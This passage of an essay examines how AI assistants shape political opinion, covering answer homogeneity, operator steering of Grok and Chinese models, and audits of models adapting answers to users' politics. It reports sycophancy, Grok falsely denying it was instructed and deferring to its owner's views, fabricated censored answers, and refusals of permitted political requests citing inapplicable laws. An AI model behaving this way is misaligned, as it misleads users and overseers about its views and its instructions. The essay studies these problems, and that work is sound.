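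Huang and colleagues conclude that people may get a different "answer bubble" from each system, with no way of knowing what another would have told them. This concern is partly the opposite of a concern about uniformity, since a population that uses several systems will draw on more sources than one that uses a single system. The evidence for a shift from varied sources to Wikipedia is mixed. Google listed Wikipedia for 81 percent of queries, while GPT-4o mini cited it for 49 percent and AI Overviews for 28 percent. But both AI systems drew more heavily on Wikipedia than on the other sources they cited, and AI Overviews used much less of the content from forums such as Reddit.

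Compared with GPT-4o mini's answers without web search, words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were also 40 percent rarer in its answers with web search and 60 percent rarer in AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also declined, but less, so the overall tone was more assertive. That could make a narrow answer seem complete, although Huang and colleagues did not study readers' reactions or the political slant of the answers. The queries date from around 2018, and most were not about politics.

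### Would switching assistants help?

Someone who worries about getting a narrow answer can ask a second assistant, but this helps only if the second one is likely to answer differently.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 25 models they analysed most closely, answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a range of iPhone cases with phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching", and two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

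These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only to give a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the same data. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request in the same chatty style.

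Some similarity remained after this correction. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, the figure was 20 or 32 percent, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river.

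People may also tend to compare time to a river, because writers have done so since antiquity. Neither team knows how varied human answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot study, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received from online workers.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter and colleagues asked models from eight families for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, using 64 different wordings. They compared each family's base model, which has only learned to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. The further training made answers less varied and tended to favour the same solutions across families. Renewable energy appeared in answers much more often, while nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems appeared less often.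 In a similar test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income appeared more often and reform of landlordism less often.

The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large assistant models than in the smaller base models. If a base model mentioned it in 10 percent of answers, an assistant model would mention it in about 83 percent. However, many of the prompts asked for a single solution in one sentence. A model that has learned to follow instructions will naturally choose the most obvious answer, and it might have listed many others if asked.

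These results suggest that switching assistants often won't produce a new idea, especially one that all developers' training makes less likely. Switching can still reveal disagreement, such as Grok's lean to the right of its rivals in Burn-Murdoch's test. A suppressed idea can also return, as in the climate study, where newer models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the earlier assistant models did.

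Changing the question may help as much as changing the assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent when they asked for something unexpected or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too unclear to classify. In the climate study, asking models to brainstorm before answering recovered some of the lost variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, kept more of that variety.

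### What could break the loop

In Qiu and colleagues' model, new evidence alone cannot break the loop above the threshold. Everyone keeps making accurate new measurements, but recycled evidence grows faster. To break the loop, people or developers have to reduce how much evidence is recycled each time. Fact-checking can do this if it makes people trust the assistant less when it has merely repeated what they already thought.

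Models can also learn from sources other than their users. Developers now train models partly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a popular mistake earns no reward. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this training and fact-checking both work against lock-in, but leave open how strongly. The effect should be weakest on questions of value, which have no checkable answer.

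A more direct approach is to teach models to recognise recycled evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports derived from earlier AI output. In a simulated three-round loop, each round added one AI-derived report and up to three simulated people who repeated it without new evidence. The method reduced drift and errors by 65 to 91 percent compared with ordinary training, depending on the model and measure. The simulation recorded where each report came from, which is much harder to establish for text on the web.

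Slower retraining may also help, according to a second mathematical model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine people who each start with one piece of information and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. These people all end up agreeing even without an assistant. The researchers ask whether an assistant that learns from people's beliefs brings them closer to the best available estimate, the average of everyone's original information.

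When a large majority group talks mostly among itself, its beliefs already have too much influence, and an assistant that retrains quickly on current opinion learns this imbalance and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if retraining is fast enough, no range of weightings of the training data makes having the assistant better than having none in every society they consider. Slower retraining makes such consistent improvement possible. Several specialised systems, each learning from people who know about one topic, improve beliefs in every case, and replacing them with one general system worsens beliefs about at least one topic.

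Like the climate study, this result supports specialised systems. It shows that an assistant retrained quickly cannot reliably make people better informed, though a particular assistant could still help a particular society. It does not show that today's assistants make people worse informed. The model also assumes that people learn nothing new after the start, so it cannot show what happens when they keep investigating for themselves.

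*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes earlier modeling work on Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying with little effort can leave a population no better off than if everyone had learned alone. In these models, the paradox also holds when people copy from an AI, but it disappears if they learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. This remedy works best when failure is obvious, as when bad advice doesn't fix a leaking tap. Someone with a mistaken belief about immigration and wages may never find out that it is wrong.

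*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model in which people's efforts to answer their own questions also add to a stock of public knowledge. An AI system can answer those questions for them, but its answers depend on that stock and add nothing to it. In the model, public knowledge collapses, and the AI's answers get worse with it, only if people sharply cut their own effort once AI can answer for them.

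## The view that the danger is control by the operator

Sycophancy and sameness are flaws that an operator may want to fix, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. People who hold the fourth view worry about a slant that the operator wants to keep. An assistant with such a slant, like the steered one described earlier, may contradict most of its users, but a single company or government decides what it tells them all.

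A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's line on immigration has to persuade or replace editors, and rivals can read the result the next morning. The operator of an AI assistant can add a sentence to the system prompt that applies to every later conversation, and those conversations are private. Even Nyhan and colleagues, who expect AI to change little, make an exception for states that control its development.

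### How a position could return as public opinion

Suppose an operator tells its assistant to favour position C, so the assistant gives C the most space in its answers. Some users come to agree and repeat C in posts, essays and articles, a few of which the assistant drafted for them. When they rate answers, they now prefer those that treat C as common sense. The next model learns from this text and these ratings, so it leans toward C even if the operator has deleted the original instruction. Pollsters then find that C has gained support, and the operator can cite the poll as proof that its assistant reflects public opinion.

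The polling step matters because opinion surveys are a natural way to judge whether an assistant is fair. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 people held C. If the assistant persuades a quarter of the other 80, a new survey will show 40 supporters, and an auditor who relies on it may conclude that C deserves 40 percent of an answer. The survey would be accurate, but the operator would have created half of the support it measured.

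Operators can change what an assistant answers, and several have done so publicly. Experiments show that an answer can change a reader's beliefs, though how long the change lasts is less certain. There is no comparable evidence that users express an operator's position in enough writing and ratings to alter the next model, or that opinion surveys have shifted as a result.

There is good evidence, however, that a powerful institution can change a model's answers through the text it publishes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for Chinese-language documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among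 documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so official wording had mostly reached the collection through other websites.

The researchers tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on scripted news answered no and cited China's "people's democracy".

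These experiments cover the part of the loop in which text influences answers. But the text came from a state's newspapers, not from people repeating what an assistant had told them.

Elon Musk has proposed a shorter loop that doesn't involve users. In June 2025 he announced that Grok would rewrite all of human knowledge, filling gaps and removing errors, and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. That October he launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with the matching Grokipedia articles. Trinity College Dublin reports that many closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

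Grokipedia has also reached people who don't use Grok. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* cites a test in which the software company Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2 percent. Google's and Microsoft's assistants have started citing it too, though it remains a minor source. The citations show that these assistants retrieve Grokipedia's pages, but not whether they were trained on them.

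### How far repetition could move someone

A person can hear the same message forever without being completely persuaded. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed a model in which people keep adjusting to what others tell them but never fully give up the opinion they started with. A simplified version shows how a steered assistant could affect one user.

Suppose Anna's opinion starts at 0 and the operator's message is at 100. If she moves 5 percent of the remaining distance toward the message each week, she is at 5 after one week and 9.75 after two. Each week leaves 95 percent of the previous week's gap, so about 7 percent of the original gap remains after a year (0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07).

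Now suppose that her earlier convictions also pull her back each week by 15 percent of the distance she has moved:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.05 × (message − old opinion) + 0.15 × (starting opinion − old opinion)

She stops moving when the two pulls are equal, which happens at 25. There, the message pulls her forward by 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 points and her convictions pull her back by 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points, so she settles a quarter of the way to the message. She gets most of the way to 25 within ten weeks, and another ten years of the same message would not move her past it.

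| Weekly pull back toward starting opinion | Anna's opinion after one year | Where she finally settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 100 |
| 1% | 80 | 83 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 15% | 25 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 10 |

The assistant is equally persuasive in every row. The rows differ only in how well its effect lasts, and this determines whether the operator gets nearly everything it wants or very little. Burn-Murdoch's formula for the effect of assistants covered a single conversation, so it could not capture this difference. If the operator stops, a pull back of 15 percent a week takes Anna from 25 to about 13 within four weeks and to 3 within three months. With no pull back, she stays where the message left her.

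If the pull comes from Anna's own memory and values, it may last for years, but if it comes from her friends, it works only while they still disagree with the message. Suppose everyone she knows starts at 0, uses the same assistant, and is drawn toward the group's current average. Her friends then move at the same pace as she does, so the average holds no one back and they all end at 100. A steered assistant would therefore have much more power over a population that relies on it than over a few users surrounded by people who don't.

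The percentages are invented. Researchers can estimate real ones by surveying people again several weeks after a conversation, and the size of the shift on the same day is a poor predictor of people's eventual views.

### An owner: xAI and Grok

xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, and its explanations make it possible to compare what the company intended with what happened. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised.

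In May, Grok began to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt early on 14 May, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that before xAI's statement, CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea, and it answered no. An assistant's account of its own instructions is evidently unreliable. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

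People caught this change quickly because it was so clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

The July changes were official. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact reports that xAI instructed Grok over the 4 July weekend to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok soon produced a series of antisemitic replies, which xAI presumably did not intend.

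The most direct case of an owner correcting an answer came in the same month. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for what he called an "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which recounts the episode, also cites a New York Times test of the May and July versions, which found that Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

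Musk's views also reached Grok in a way that xAI apparently had not planned. The programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison (2025, *Grok*) found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, which did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. For another user, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

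Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave essentially the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also planned to fix the underlying model, because deferring to Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI".

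So the record contains at least one deliberate correction by the owner, two changes that xAI attributes to unauthorised editing, and a habit that probably arose in training. Outsiders have only xAI's word that it had not approved the two changes, made in February and May. Whatever the cause, most of the episodes that involved Musk's interests or opinions favoured him, as critics of concentrated ownership would expect.

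### A state that mandates content

xAI's rules bind one product. In China, the state sets rules for every assistant that companies offer to the mainland public. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company that discovers illegal content has to stop producing it, correct the fault by such means as further training, and report it to the authorities. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

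A national standard in force since November 2025 turns these principles into tests. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 risks, including invasion of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them. An appendix recommends that companies keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

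The appendix also recommends two sets of at least 500 test questions each, one that the model must refuse to answer and one that it must not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A model would therefore fail the test if it refused to answer questions on these subjects, or if its answer harmed the national image. Another clause tells companies to make answers conform better to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". In a country where the state controls the media, this comes close to making the feedback loop official policy, because the state helps form the perception that models then have to match.

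In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question in up to 100 conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

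Some of the answers that the Chinese models did give were false or left out the main point. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, omitted the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. A refusal at least shows users that something is missing, but someone who has never heard of Liu may believe the false description.

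Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the gap. One is that Chinese training text reflects decades of censorship. If this were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when asked in English. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Another is that the Chinese models were weaker or more cautious. In that case they should also have refused ordinary questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study that dated from before the 2023 rules took effect.

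These findings are consistent with companies restricting answers to comply with the law. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot establish the cause, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. Most of the models date from 2023, and the tests bypassed the consumer apps, which can also erase a conversation or suspend an account. Still, the written mandate, the compliance test and the concentration of restrictions on sensitive topics are together the strongest evidence available of an operator controlling political answers on a large scale.

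### Slant that nobody ordered

American assistants also give answers that suit the Chinese government, although it has no authority over them. Waight and colleagues found that models' answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English. Judges picked the Chinese version as more favourable 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English.

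The researchers attribute this mainly to training data and believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Those models are now old, but Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current ones and found the results held. The newer models completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media more often than the older ones. Of the nine current models he compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

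That last result suggests a rough way to tell the two kinds of slant apart. Slant from state newspapers should be strongest in those newspapers' language, while slant that an operator imposes on the whole product should appear in every language, as Pan and Xu also found for refusals. The test can't settle individual cases, because a company could write a rule for one language only, and training text in one language can affect answers in another.

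Retrieval can produce a similar slant. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users asked AI systems questions in their country's own language, 16.7 percent of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 percent when they asked in English. An analysis of broader data found no significant preference for state media overall, so the problem seems to depend on the language of the question. It may be worst in languages with little text from other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

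Caution about the law can also lead an assistant to enforce a foreign government's restrictions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with requests sent from Australia for flyers and poems criticizing political leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about leaders in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent in five freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thai or Cambodian laws against insulting the monarch, which did not apply to a user in Australia. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid the problem.

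Whether a slant was deliberate greatly affects how easily it can be fixed, though it makes no difference to someone reading the answer. A company can delete a bad instruction in minutes once someone exposes it. Slant from training data has no author to expose, and the company may not know it exists until someone compares answers across languages or countries.

### A state that sets conditions as a buyer

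The American federal government has tried to influence assistants through its contracts. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". But the order also takes a side on what counts as ideology. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI, and Brookings notes that its broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

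The guidance for agencies is much drier. Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it on 11 December in a memorandum titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts, and vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, filters, tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They may end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the memorandum reads like rules for high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title.

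The neutrality principle applies to partisan judgments that developers "intentionally encode", except those that the user asked for or can easily see. An instruction to favour one party would seem to break the rule if it were secret, but might not if it were published. Unintended slant, such as the difference between answers in Chinese and English, would fall outside this part of the rule, though the requirement to be truthful could still cover it.

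Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Later that month, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend those contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

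The government has less power as a buyer than as a regulator, because a company can decline the contract and still sell to everyone else. The worry is that a company will find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers, so the government's preferences will also reach the public. How much this happens depends on how agencies interpret the principles and how much federal business a company could lose.

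### Seven chatbots compared

Brookings looked for signs that political pressure had changed the leading assistants. It gave two political quizzes to ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok, and to two products from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The quizzes were the Political Compass Test, which has 62 questions on social and economic issues, and the Pew Research Center's typology quiz, which has 16. The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer. If an assistant refused to choose an option, they repeated the request up to five times.

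Apart from Grok, the mainstream assistants that answered still leaned left, with no meaningful move toward the administration's views. The tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, but seem to predate the December guidance, so they can't show whether the guidance had any effect. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier researcher's test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Either xAI had changed some answers without giving the model a consistent outlook, or the quizzes measure such an outlook poorly, and Brookings thinks both problems are real.

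The two conservative products show that an operator's intent is not enough to steer an assistant. Arya landed at the conservative extreme of Pew's scale and rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and sometimes scrambled the words of its replies. Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity's search engine, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative and often irrelevant to the question. Its operator had changed the sources that users see but not the positions in the answers, which still placed it on the left in both quizzes.

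A quiz that makes an assistant choose an option is a poor guide to how it answers people's ordinary questions. Gemini consistently refused to choose, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually refused. The comparison is better at detecting large changes, and it showed that one mainstream owner had noticeably shifted its assistant's answers while the others had not.

### Competition, published rules and the need for some policy

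Defenders of operators can reply that nobody has to use Grok. Users who dislike an assistant's politics can switch to another, and a company that wants customers from every party has a reason to avoid offending half of them. In the model above, two assistants with opposite messages and equal pull would leave Anna halfway between their positions.

Competition protects people only if they use more than one assistant or choose one for its accuracy. Gab built Arya for people who wanted a conservative assistant, and if everyone picks the product that agrees with them, the market recreates the echo chamber. Rival models also share some of their slant because developers train them on similar text. Competition is a good defense against a single wayward owner but a poor one against a state. In China, competing services all face the same content rules, and the regulator can order technical measures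 against foreign services that don't comply.

Companies can also publish their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects, to present several perspectives where people disagree, and generally to keep its opinions on contested political issues to itself. Both documents let firms that deploy a model change some of its defaults. Publishing the rules lets critics object to one before it does harm and point to a broken promise when an assistant behaves differently.

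Grok's history shows how much publishing prompts helps and where it falls short. Willison could rule out a simple explanation for the searches because Grok readily disclosed its prompt. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, had said that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. But xAI blamed July's antisemitic replies on a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and Willison found that this line was not in xAI's published prompts. Even with a complete and accurate prompt, no one could have predicted from it that Grok would look up its owner's opinions. Outsiders still have to test what the assistant does, because published rules show only what an operator claims to want.

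The most basic reply is that every assistant needs some policy. Someone has to decide whether it gives an opinion, lists the arguments or declines when a user asks whether abortion should be legal. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who consider perfect political neutrality impossible, partly because even a moderate position is a political position. Refusing is also a choice. Gemini avoided trouble on the Brookings quizzes by not answering, but when Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against the king of Thailand, the refusal favored the king.

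The premise of this reply is correct, since no operator can avoid influencing what people hear, but operators still differ. If an operator publishes its assistant's policy, users can read the policy, compare the answers with it and leave if they object. Someone in Beijing who asks about Liu Xiaobo and reads about a Japanese scientist has little reason to suspect that the answer needs checking.

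## Do assistants change their political answers to suit the user?

Auditors can tell the mirror from the uniform assistant in the earlier example by asking an assistant the same question on behalf of people with different politics. Several teams did this in 2026, with results ranging from a barely measurable shift to complete reversals of position. The teams tested different models, asked different kinds of questions, and gave the models very different amounts of information about the user.

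### Real accounts in the last days of a campaign

The most realistic of these audits used people's own ChatGPT accounts. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 American users between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about the candidates, the Trump administration and local election news. Some were requests for advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas would best suit a voter worried mainly about living costs.

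Participants told the researchers which party they favoured, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT, which could only infer it from earlier conversations. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary a little even if memory has no effect. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

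With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale, which spans six points. If the shifts for Democrats and Republicans were equal and opposite, memory would put their answers about 0.17 points apart.

The judges found that ChatGPT told the user how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. For example, two people who ask about tariffs might both read that prices rose and that some factories benefited, but one answer might be mostly about the prices.

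The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. It also measures only the effect of memory. With memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and approximate location, so even those answers may be slightly personalised. The average can also hide large differences between users. If ChatGPT's memory held useful clues about the politics of only one participant in five, an average shift of 0.10 would mean a shift of 0.50 for those people and none for the rest.

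### Who gets an answer

Timoneda used invented users instead of real ones, so their politics could be assigned at random. The experiment consisted of 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and smaller models from Google and Mistral. In the conversations about abortion, the user discussed the subject and explained their views over several messages, then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's views, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The scripts never named a party or ideology, but every system could tell roughly where the user stood when asked to guess.

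Two AI judges scored each position from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If an answer described both sides without endorsing a view, Timoneda counted it as a refusal rather than giving it a middle score. To see why this matters, suppose one assistant refuses to answer anyone, another recommends a compromise to everyone, and a third gives liberals answers that score 10 and conservatives answers that score 0. If refusals counted as 5, all three would average 5, although only the third tells people what they want to hear.

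| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position, by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate for all users |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | None |

The adaptation is clearest in GPT-5.5, because it nearly always answered. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged out to a compromise. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.79, so it moved toward both sides by similar amounts. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals roughly centrist answers.

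Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. It gave some of those conservatives a liberal answer and others a conservative one, so it was more willing to take a position with them but not reliably more willing to agree.

Apart from GPT-5.5, the systems took so few positions on abortion that their averages are not very reliable. Claude's averages are based on 65 answers and Grok's on 122. Timoneda also ran a very strict test that treated every refusal as whatever position would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only the result for GPT-5.5 held under this test.

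An assistant could also send a user several sympathetic replies before saying that it takes no side. DeepSeek and Mistral took no position in about three quarters of their answers to the direct question, but their replies to the user's earlier remarks had already drifted toward the user's side. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these remarks averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

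The pattern changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 percent of the time whatever the user thought, while DeepSeek mostly answered and agreed with the user. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six systems adapted to the user's taste. Timoneda takes this as evidence that the systems are restrained on political topics by policy, not because they can't adapt. That seems right, although it doesn't show that each developer planned its system's particular pattern. When a user sympathised with the Nazi period, every system always condemned Nazism.

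At the end of each abortion conversation, the user also asked whether people should have free access to guns, which they had not discussed. Only Grok's answers about guns varied with the user's views on abortion.

Grok also changed between versions. When Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, the positions it took averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberals, for whom its positions averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but its averages for strong conservatives were still below 1. An ordinary bias score would have shown little of this change, because the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72 if refusals count as 5. The new pattern fits Musk's stated aims for Grok, but an outside test can't show whether xAI intended it.

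### Telling the model who is asking

In other audits, researchers told the model about the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political quizzes and survey questions and collected 30,990 responses. In some conditions, they added one sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

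The researchers focused on 500 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share rose to between 85 and 93 percent for a self-described progressive Democrat and fell to between 14 and 43 percent for a conservative Republican.

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far for conservatives as for progressives, measured by the distance between a model's answers and the spread of answers in each party. Measured by the share of questions, the shift was about three times as large for conservatives (28 to 62 percentage points) as for progressives (10 to 17). This is partly because models that already lean left have little room to move further left.

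Another possible reason is that the models already assume a left-leaning user. The researchers asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. With no information about the user, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a progressive user and 19 percent for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely user, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of their replies.

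Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits that find a left-wing slant partly measure how models adapt their answers when they infer that an academic is asking. If so, quiz results like those from Brookings may not reflect the answers a conservative user gets. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Telling the models that an academic was testing them hardly changed their answers, which we would expect if they had already inferred this, but also if they lean left whether or not an academic is asking. The wording of the added sentence is also a problem, because a model could treat "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative's point of view.

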